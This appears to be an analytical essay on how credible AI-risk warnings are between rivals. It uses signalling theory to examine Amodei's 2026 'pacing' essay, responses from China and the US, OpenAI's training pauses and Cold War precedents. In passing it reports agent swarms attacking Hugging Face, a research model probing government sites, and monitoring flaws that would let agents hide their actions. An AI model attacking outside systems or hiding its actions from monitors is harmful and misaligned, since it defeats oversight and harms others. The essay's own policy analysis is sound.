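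Let *v*₁ be what the sender gains in state 1 if the first receiver picks the fitting action and not the other one, and let *v*₂ be the same gain in state 2. Either number is negative if the sender would prefer the receiver to get it wrong. In private, the sender has no reason to lie to this receiver as long as neither number is below zero. The same goes for the second receiver, with gains *w*₁ and *w*₂. In public the sender has to tell both receivers the same thing, so only the totals matter:

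*v*₁ + *w*₁ ≥ 0 and *v*₂ + *w*₂ ≥ 0.

A sender who would be honest with each receiver in private will also be honest in public. A sender who would lie to both in private may still be honest in public, and a sender credible to only one of them in private may lose that credibility in public.

Suppose the CEO of an AI company knows whether the danger from the next generation of systems is serious or minor. In either case, the CEO wants a competitor to slow down and investors to keep their shares. But the competitor should slow down, and investors should sell, only if the danger is serious. With the invented numbers below, neither would believe what the CEO told them privately, but both could believe a public statement.

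| Who hears the message | Sender's gain from honesty if the danger is serious | Sender's gain from honesty if it is minor | Can they believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor alone | 3 | −2 | No |
| Investors alone | −1 | 4 | No |
| Competitor and investors | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Beijing alone | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Washington alone | 3 | −4 | No |
| Beijing and Washington | 5 | −3 | No |

If the danger is minor and the head exaggerates it, the head would gain 2 by slowing the competitor but lose 4 by frightening investors. If the danger is serious and the head plays it down, the head would gain 1 from investors but lose 3 from the competitor. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that wants bond-rating agencies to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor.

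The last three rows show the opposite effect, called subversion. The head and Beijing both want China to restrain its developers if the danger is serious but not if it is minor, so Beijing could believe a private message. Washington is deciding whether to tighten export controls on chips, and the head wants tighter controls whatever the danger. In public, the head would therefore call the danger serious even if it were minor. Beijing learns nothing from the public warning, even though it and the head still want the same thing from China.

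The model assumes that receivers care only about their own choices, but Beijing cares a great deal about what Washington does with export controls. A Chinese official who believed the message might still attack it in public to avoid helping the case for controls. The model also assumes that everyone knows what the sender wants, but much of the argument about Amodei was over what he wanted.

### From a resignation to a call for restraint

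The sequence began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his posts, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His first post had 172 million views when Mok copied it.

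Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people there believed. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. It was awkward for a senior employee to say this about his own company, so outsiders had more reason to believe him than a press release.

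Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that the industry needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path but that the details needed work. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, also counts Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters.

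Mok thought the replies came so fast that they "almost seem coordinated". They could have been, but all these men had already had a summer of incidents and the July petition from AI company employees to think about. Amodei took his title phrase from that petition, "Pacing the Frontier", so employees were probably one of his audiences too. Mok quotes an Axios report that Musk had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 pause letter.

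The endorsements committed nobody to much. Hassabis used his to mention a standards body he had already proposed. Altman's announcement that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 came out the same day, but he had made it in an interview on Friday, before the essay appeared.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

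He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take long enough to make each model safe and that outside evaluators should confirm they had, not that companies should stop training models. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With current models, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

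His requests went to different audiences:

- **Frontier companies:** Give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- **Washington:** Require the same of other companies, and help companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
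- **Washington, about China:** Refuse to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside the country, as Stan reports. Also stop Chinese companies from distilling American models without permission, meaning training their own models on the outputs.
- **Washington and other governments, with China:** Try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify that they complied.

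Amodei also wrote in the essay that any slowdown by American companies must be "limited by the lead" they had over authoritarian regimes (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slowed down more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were "carefully preventing", and perhaps gain the means to dominate democracies militarily.

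### Who spoke for Beijing

Headlines made the Chinese response sound more uniform than it was. On 14 September 2026, a Reuters reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the call for a slowdown and about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security. Guo replied that everyone should promote open and inclusive development, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance (official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*).

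Guo mentioned neither Amodei nor chips. Since the question covered two subjects, "fear-mongering" could have meant frightening people about AI or frightening Americans about China. The word "confrontation" beside it suggests the second meaning, at least in part. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, presented the answer as a response to the proposed curbs.

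The vagueness may have been deliberate. In one version of Farrell and Gibbons's model, a boss has two candidates for a promotion, and each will stay with the firm if their chances look reasonable, so the boss does best by telling them nothing. Guo was speaking ten days before Xi Jinping was due in Washington, and a firmer answer would have disappointed one of his two audiences, either the Americans who hoped for talks or the Chinese readers who expected him to stand up to an American company.

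The phrase "Cold War" came from newspapers. In an editorial on 13 September, *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial said that Amodei's real purpose was to curb China's AI and protect an American monopoly. On the same day, Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) accused America's "tech right" of serving up a Cold War script. It said the essay only seemed to oppose "involution", a Chinese term for self-defeating competition. Both newspapers belong to the Communist Party and are unlikely to contradict its policy, but an editorial does not commit the government to anything.

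Two other words were repeated even further from their original source. Global Times reported in the headline of *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) that the proposed curbs had been "slammed" as "hostile" and "groundless". Both words came from one telecoms commentator, Xiang Ligang. Three days later, the Russian state outlet Sputnik used both in its own headline, *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

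Xiang mainly objected that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for both China's cooperation and measures against China. The newspaper also quoted Amodei's prediction that the measures would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years, when he expected AI to matter most geopolitically. Amodei had openly stated the aim of keeping China behind, so Chinese readers did not have to infer it.

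### The warning or the demands?

Chinese officials were already discussing the danger. Xi had spoken in July of losing control of AI, and ABC News reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. *Global Times* argued that excluding China from innovation would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", so its editors probably did not think such risks were an American invention.

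This fits subversion fairly well. Beijing attacked the message that came with demands for export controls but accepted, in its own words, much of the danger it described. However, Chinese leaders had taken up the subject before September, so they did not learn about it from Amodei. They also mean several things by AI security, including political control, and may not have had in mind the runaway agents he described.

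There is also no sign that they accepted his timetable. Farrell and Gibbons point out that when there are three possible states, a sender may be able to reveal one of them but not distinguish between the other two. Beijing could likewise have believed that the danger was more than minor without being able to tell whether it was months or many years away. A sender with a stake in the outcome has most to gain by exaggerating the urgency.

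The same warning without the demands would be a better test, and the 2023 pause letter comes closest to that. As far as the published survey shows, the letter's Chinese opponents did not accuse Americans of wanting to hold China back. But the letter appeared only about six months after Washington's first broad chip controls. By 2026, a Chinese ministry had far more reason to be suspicious, whatever the next American warning contained.

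Some obstacles would have remained even without the chip demands. Before the summit, Palmer (2026) wrote in *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety* that the two leaders had fundamentally different ideas about the technology and how to regulate it. Carr (2026) pointed out in *As US tech leaders call for rules on AI* that China already had rules. Chinese officials who had been regulating AI for years could easily have seen an American executive's sudden call for restraint as an American problem.

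The essay also gave Chinese scientists who share Amodei's fears a reason to resent it. Shultz objects that Amodei implied, without evidence, that people in China were unconcerned about losing control of AI. Scientists such as Andrew Yao had been warning about it for years. Amodei's claim that American companies were "carefully preventing" the risks is also hard to reconcile with his own account of incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

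Beijing seems to have rejected the demands and distrusted the man making them. It seems neither to have denied the danger nor to have agreed that it was urgent. Private records could change this conclusion, because a Chinese official who secretly found the warning persuasive would have had good reason to say the same things in public.

### Washington's reading, and Moscow's

Amodei evidently had readers in Washington in mind when he wrote about China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him agreeing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger. Amodei's essay could also reassure an American politician who feared that a slowdown meant surrender, since companies would give up only time they could spare.

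On 13 September Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating concerns about AI and said he wanted to keep America's lead because whoever wins AI, wins. He also called talk of the danger a hoax that helped China. David Sacks, the investor who had advised him on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", his new name for people he had already accused of profiting from fear.

Other Republicans were less dismissive of the danger but no more eager to slow down. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites Reuters reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Johnson was arguing against a halt, which Amodei had not proposed. Bessent said laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important.

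Trump denied that the danger was serious, while Chinese newspapers mainly denied that Amodei's remedy was about the danger. Leavy, who sided with Trump, called the plan a gift to China because the slowdown would delay America. Chinese commentators called it containment because the controls would leave China with fewer chips. The Chinese experts in Qi's article thought the quarrel among Americans was superficial, since both camps wanted to contain China.

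So the demands about China probably made the warning harder to believe in Beijing without winning over the White House. They may have helped Amodei with less prominent American readers. It is hard to know how Washington would have received an essay that left China out, and Trump might have been even harsher.

In Moscow, the Kremlin envoy Kirill Dmitriev said that the genie could not be put back. Putin had answered calls for a moratorium in much the same way in 2023. Their objection is about whether AI development can be stopped, and it leaves open whether AI is dangerous. Like Johnson's reply, it is more effective against a halt than against a plan to take more time between models.

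### Why Amodei kept the two together

Amodei saw the controls as part of the safety plan. If American companies can safely slow down only by the length of their lead, anything that lengthens the lead gives them more time for safety research. If they are six months ahead, for example, they can spend six months making their systems safer before a Chinese competitor catches up, and controls that extend the lead to nine months would give them three more.

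Anthropic had made a related case in an earlier paper with two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead in AI. In the other, China is competitive near the frontier, and Anthropic warned of a "destabilizing neck-and-neck" race. *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this case, since a team in its model takes more care when it has a bigger known lead. But greater enmity makes the team take less care, so if controls doubled both the lead and the enmity, the leader would be no more careful than before.

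Timing is a bigger difficulty. Amodei expected controls to widen the lead over three to five years, but he feared a catastrophic swarm within six to twelve months. New limits on chip sales could add little to the lead by then, although closing off remote access to data centres might work faster. Over the shorter period, American companies would mostly have to rely on their existing lead.

An agreement with China would free them from that limit, since neither side would fall behind if both slowed down. Whether controls help therefore depends on what they do to the chance of an agreement. As an invented example, suppose an agreement would allow a slowdown of 24 months, and there is a 30% chance of getting one without new controls. With a lead of six months as the fallback, the expected slowdown is

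0.3 × 24 + 0.7 × 6 = 11.4 months.

If controls raise the fallback to nine months and leave a probability *p* of agreement, the expected slowdown is 9 + 15*p* months. This exceeds 11.4 months only if *p* is above 16%. Controls would still be worth having if they reduced the chance of agreement from 30% to 20%, but would backfire if they reduced it to 10%.

Defenders and critics of the essay disagree mainly about that probability. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that neither country wanted the other to control a technological chokepoint. She said it was unclear from Beijing's perspective what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington was also restricting China's access to computing power.

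Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. But he thinks Washington could help bring about a mutual slowdown by threatening to throttle trade. This treats restrictions as something to bargain with, and China would have to believe that agreeing would spare it from them. Amodei instead wanted coordination while the controls stayed in place, and he again asked the United States to pursue both in his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask what China would get for slowing down, apart from a lower risk of disaster.

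Bauschard accepts that America cannot stop developing AI while China continues, but doubts that a larger lead would be safe. He argues that Beijing could see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act before it was too late. He also finds Amodei inconsistent about what the leader would gain. Amodei warned that AI might escape human control, yet assumed that China could control it when he described how China could use it against democracies. The two fears are compatible if either outcome is possible, but the more likely AI is to escape control, the less a country gains by getting it first.

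### What the companies did

In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, the first step it had promised. He also proposed legislation requiring companies to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits so that AI could not take over its own development entirely, and would pace progress at the frontier more generally. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these rules voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time.

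Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He opened both essays with the diseases AI might cure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found these openings frustrating and thought Amodei felt obliged to write them. Safety researchers are only one of Amodei's audiences, and readers who suspect him of hating technology may have more need of the reassurance these openings offer.

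Outsiders cannot yet tell whether Anthropic slowed down. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the estimate covers the year from October 2025, most of which came before the essay. The evaluators may eventually use their access to provide better evidence, if Anthropic lets them publish it.

It is also hard to credit the call with much of what competitors did. OpenAI had paused training before the essay appeared, and Hassabis had already proposed his standards body. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also wanted to pace the frontier, but Altman had said so on the day of the essay. The clearest change was in what the heads of competing companies, especially Altman, were willing to say in public.

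Huang, who sells chips to most of these companies, remained opposed. Parekh observed that the companies were proposing to slow down and asking the government to make everyone do the same. That decision was now up to the president, who had just rejected the idea.

### What Washington did

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump and the leaders of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei later said that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It did not include the limits on the pace of progress that he had asked for in his second step.

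Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the constitution's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Johnson had said much the same two weeks earlier. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that Trump signed an executive order the same day the constitution appeared, making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. Trump's new brand name for AI is almost the same word Bostrom had used in 2014 for machines that might escape human control.

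The warnings probably contributed to the accord, since a president who considered the danger a complete hoax would have had little reason to want one. But Amodei's essay was only one possible cause. Members of Congress had been asking for new rules since the posts by Coxon and Hubinger, and the attack by OpenAI's agents had given the government a reason to act that did not depend on anyone's forecast. A voluntary accord was also an easy way to head off stricter laws.

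### The Trump–Xi meeting and the talks on AI

American and Chinese officials had been planning to discuss the risks of frontier AI in mid-September, before the summit. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) suggested that they agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. The two governments had planned the talks before Amodei published his essay, so it cannot have prompted them.

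The main known result of Xi's visit was more modest. According to Amodei, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would matter greatly if a swarm of agents escaped human control. It doesn't require either side to trust the other's intentions or to slow down, which is probably why they could agree on it so soon after questioning each other's motives.

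A few days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*The Star*, 2026). This seems inconsistent with the hotline. He may have been rejecting a joint slowdown rather than an emergency line, or he may have been speaking to voters who dislike concessions to China. Farrell and Gibbons use summits as an example of subversion. If leaders had to negotiate entirely in public, they argue, their need to impress other audiences might leave only "vacuous posturing". Trump's remarks to reporters, like the editorials in *Global Times*, are therefore a poor guide to what his officials told their Chinese counterparts in private.

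Putin said AI came up again when he met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November. As of early December, neither meeting was known to have produced an agreement on the pace of AI development.

### What Chinese developers did

No leading Chinese developer joined the companies that endorsed the call that weekend, and Amodei had not asked any to. His first step was for frontier companies in general, but he wanted Washington to enforce it, and his second was explicitly for companies in democratic countries. The plan involved China only in the third step, through its government. A Chinese company that carried on as before was therefore not refusing a request, and its conduct is weak evidence of whether it believed the warning.

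The Chinese government was meanwhile encouraging companies to spread their technology. On the weekend that Amodei published his essay, Xi proposed an initiative on open-source AI at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, and said China would help establish a shared community for it. He must have prepared the proposal before the essay appeared. The initiative suited Chinese developers, whose models were often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable.

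There is no public evidence that any Chinese developer slowed down or sped up because of Amodei's call. Any later effect may come through the controls he asked for. A company that expects to lose access to American chips has a reason to stockpile them and to switch to Chinese ones, whatever it thinks about the danger of AI.

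## What makes a warning credible to a rival

Beijing had an obvious reason to distrust Amodei's September call, because he paired it with demands for controls on China. A warning is more believable without such demands. It is also more believable if the sender gives something up by making it, if people on the rival's own side give the same warning, or if outsiders can check the claim.

### When the sender pays

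OpenAI accepted a setback in 2026 when it twice paused work on its most advanced models. The first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in the company's safety rules.

The first pause was narrow. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other experiments with Astra. OpenAI did not say that it had stopped pretraining, and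 it had released Astra by 11 September.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. *OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026), a commentary in the *Beijing News*, says the pause covered training, evaluation and any use of the newest models with tools.

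| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold for longer | Announced on 25–26 September; training resumed on 1 October |
| Scope | Reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, and some other work | Training, evaluation and tool use with the newest models |
| Outside checks | OpenAI said it intended to involve outside organisations | Evaluators had not verified OpenAI's repairs to its safeguards by late October |

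Pausing probably hurt OpenAI. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. OpenAI was also falling behind commercially, which gave it strong reasons to keep training. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion at OpenAI and more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic.

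But an insincere company might have paused too, since carrying on after its agents had attacked another firm could have brought lawsuits or a government order. Suppose that after such an incident sincere developers would pause with probability 0.9 and opportunists with probability 0.6. A rival that initially put the probability that OpenAI was sincere at 0.5 would raise it only to 0.6 after seeing the pause, compared with 0.89 in the earlier example, where opportunists rarely paused.

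A shortage of computing power may have made the second pause less of a sacrifice, because chips that are not training models might be able to serve customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman was talking to his staff about a joint pause while demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

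OpenAI was also following its already published *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the critical threshold. The first pause is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI was newly alarmed, but it is some evidence that OpenAI keeps its promises, which matters to a competitor deciding whether to trust its next promise.

Outsiders had few ways to confirm any of this. According to 刘, online commenters described a "black box", and one wondered whether other labs would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. In BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили*, Russian experts doubted that OpenAI would give its competitors time and thought publicity might be part of the reason for the pause. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company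 announced the end of the second pause on 23 October, about three weeks after training had restarted. A competitor that had paused in response could have stayed paused for those weeks while OpenAI was training.

Researchers who resign may risk their own money, as Kokotajlo did when he left OpenAI, but others give up less. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, said that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. He may have been sincere, but moving to a competitor is a smaller sacrifice than leaving the industry. An official in Beijing also can't learn from a resignation what the American government intends.

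A company could also pause in a way that limits its losses. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a lab stop its capability research publicly and on its own terms, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume training if no competitor follows. An opportunistic lab could also bear these smaller losses, so such a pause would reveal less about a lab's sincerity than an open-ended one, but it would still give competitors a chance to reciprocate. Irving admits that a conditional pause is not always easier to obtain than a simple one, because the company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about how others respond.

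### The same warning from both sides

A government can dismiss a foreign warning as a tool of foreign policy, but doing so is harder when its own scientists agree with the warning. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyses a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, and never helps if they are biased in the same direction. Beijing should therefore learn more when an American company and a Chinese scientist agree than when two American companies do, provided the Chinese scientist does not share the companies' bias.

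People from both sides signed the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, a single sentence about the risk of extinction from AI. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Zeng Yi and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who headed an AI institute at Tsinghua University.

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at the statement carefully, and about a week later announced the summit that took place at Bletchley Park. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address and proposed an international panel of experts. But Sunak had met the heads of the three labs before the statement appeared, and ChatGPT had already drawn governments' attention to AI. The statement probably made extinction a more respectable subject for officials, but the labs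 whose leaders signed it kept training larger models.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety produced more detailed proposals. Senior scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang, first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England, and later met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Anthropic warned of a similar danger two years later, so Chinese officials did not have to rely on an American company for the warning.

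It is hard to find a policy that these meetings changed. The Chinese leadership set its goal of supervising AI safety four months after the Beijing meeting, but the Bletchley summit and the new foreign institutes are at least as likely to have influenced it. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a much narrower commitment than the scientists had proposed. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that agreement among scientists has not stopped their governments from diverging.

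Shared warnings have other weaknesses. The participants in the dialogues read many of the same papers, so their views are not fully independent. They may also share a bias, since they could all benefit from more funding for safety research. Agreement among companies can also look like collusion. 罗 reports that on 18 September 2026, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies that make them in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down research.

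### What outsiders can check

Independent evaluators are best at confirming that a model can do something, because one success proves it. They can also find faults that the developer missed. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal system in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Reuters. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

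It is much harder to confirm that something is absent. Patell and Guest point out that a state worried about American AI would need to know that the systems it had heard of were harmless and that there were no others. To rule out secret data centres, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States. Even a safe model might not stay safe, because anyone with access to its weights can cheaply undo some common kinds of safety training.

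The rival also has to trust the evaluators. A British or American institute can reassure a competitor in California more easily than it can reassure a ministry in Beijing, which may suspect the institute of working for the British or American government. Evaluators also face the conflict between openness and secrecy that led to the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Some claims avoid this conflict because outsiders can check the result without learning how to build the model. While OpenAI's agents were testing its defences during the second pause, the company found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers then released updated versions and published a record of the flaw, so any competitor could examine it without seeing how OpenAI had trained its agents. This was good evidence that AI-assisted testing could find serious weaknesses, but competitors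 could learn little from it about whether OpenAI could control its agents.

### Warnings that ask for nothing

A warning without a demand gives a suspicious listener less to object to. The 2023 statement did not ask anyone to pause, accept inspections or give up chips, which probably made it easier for competitors and Chinese scientists to sign. 罗's commentary shows how a Chinese reader could accept a warning and still distrust the demands that came with it. 罗 concluded that the incidents at OpenAI were real and the warnings were not a performance, but suspected regulatory capture because the companies calling for a slowdown were in the lead. They had also just released new models and were still competing for customers. Anthropic had cut the price of its new Claude Opus 5.5 by 20%, and GPT-6 Sol cost almost half as much as OpenAI's previous model. 罗 wanted rules that treated everyone alike.

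However, a sender can leave out demands to avoid committing itself to anything. Companies run by executives who signed the 2023 statement opposed California's SB 1047 a year later. A listener may also imagine a demand that nobody made, as Putin perhaps did when he responded to a call for a six-month pause as though it were a call to ban technological development.

A warning can be more credible if it comes with a demand that would hurt the sender more than its rivals. A freeze on the most advanced models, for example, would hurt a leading company more than its smaller competitors. Those competitors would still need to check that the leader was complying. But some measures that favour the sender may be necessary, so a rival that rejects all of them risks rejecting one that is needed.

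### A sacrifice that Moscow took for a cover story

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. He did not make this conditional on Soviet action. Yet the Soviet Union started a much larger programme in the early 1970s, at about the time it signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons.

Ken Alibek was a deputy head of Biopreparat, the ostensibly civilian organisation that ran much of this work. He wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and thought the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. Alibek was well placed to know what people inside Biopreparat believed, but he joined only in 1975, so he could not have seen how Soviet leaders reacted in 1969. He also wrote the book after defecting to the United States.

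Nixon also gave up less than it seemed when he renounced biological weapons. Jonathan Tucker found in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) that American officials doubted the weapons' military value and already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon also hoped to discourage other countries from acquiring a cheap means of mass killing. A Soviet planner could reasonably conclude that Nixon had given up something he did not need, although that would not be a reason to think he was lying.

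The American government may also have made its own promise less credible. The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that American intelligence had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret biological weapons programme. If he is right, Soviet intelligence had what looked like evidence that Nixon was breaking his public promise. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small amount of shellfish toxin despite the president's orders. This was far from a weapons programme, and the disclosure came too late to explain the Soviet decision, but it gave sceptics in Moscow a real violation to cite.

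Historians also give reasons for the Soviet programme that have little to do with Nixon. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas trace Soviet work on biological weapons back to the 1920s. They describe how scientists, above all the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, persuaded the leadership in the early 1970s that new methods in molecular biology could produce better weapons. The scientists also wanted money for a field that Soviet ideology had held back for decades. Disbelief in Nixon's renunciation may therefore have served to justify a programme that powerful people wanted anyway. Historians cannot settle this without military records that Russia has kept closed.

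Neither Nixon's decision nor the convention provided for inspections that could have answered these suspicions. Inspection can persuade an individual even when his institution has reasons not to be persuaded. Alibek visited American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and, by his own account, found no offensive programme and changed his mind. His superiors still wanted a report that accused the Americans of having one.

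### How the United States might show restraint

A rival that believes AI is dangerous may still fear that whoever builds it first will use it as a weapon. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries before it has AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. They worry that another government might start a war to prevent the United States from gaining a decisive strategic advantage and using it to threaten that government's survival, which they call "trampling". They assume only that a rival might fear such an advantage, not that it is possible.

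They identify two problems with any promise of restraint. The "power shift problem" is that a penalty large enough to hold the United States to its promise today might seem trivial once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. The "type shift problem" is that American intentions might change, either because new leaders took office or because the prospect of dominance changed the current ones.

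Sacrifices that the United States makes regardless of what it does later are particularly weak evidence of restraint. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to any American government, and that an aggressive one expects to gain another 20 by dominating its rivals afterwards. A restrained government would give up as much as 10 to reassure them, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 30, so it would match any sacrifice the restrained government was willing to make. This reverses Spence's condition, because the insincere sender gains more from the signal.

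If the United States placed a deposit worth 25 in escrow and would lose it only by trampling a rival, even an aggressive US government would be better off keeping its promise. But if advanced AI raised the gain from trampling to 200, the same deposit would no longer be enough.

| Measure | Type | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private diplomatic assurances | Cheap talk | Aggressive states can give them too |
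| Public promises to respect other countries' survival | Tied hands | Voters may not punish a breach, and other states may no longer be able to |
| Expensive gestures made now | Sunk costs | An aggressive state would make them too |
| Continuing expenses that the state cannot avoid | Installment costs | An aggressive state would accept them too |
| Assets held in escrow | Reducible costs | The deposit may be too small, and there is little precedent |
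| Respect for sovereignty written into the documents that define how AI models should behave | Signal, or a guarantee if models always obey | Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably |
| Chips designed to prevent certain dangerous capabilities | Guarantee | The technology may take years, and ordinary research could still lead to weapons |

Patell and Guest call the guarantees in the last two rows "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling very difficult or impossible. These guarantees would be the most reassuring measures if they worked. However, an AI system that refused to design a weapon might still help build a successor that would agree to design one. Preventing this could require fixing the goals of all later systems, which would make mistakes harder to correct and could let someone lock in harmful principles.

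Besides conveying private assurances, regular diplomatic talks let American officials renew their promises as governments change and find out whether their counterparts believe them. Patell and Guest also consider changes to personnel, internal procedures and war powers. They think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be.

One objection to Patell and Guest's plan is that companies, not the government, are building advanced AI. They reply that the government may buy the technology or take closer control of it, and that adversaries may assume it already controls the companies. They quote a study by Xiao, which found that Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power. The other objection is that America should not make concessions to its adversaries. Patell and Guest answer that avoiding a war would benefit the United States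 too, and that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory.

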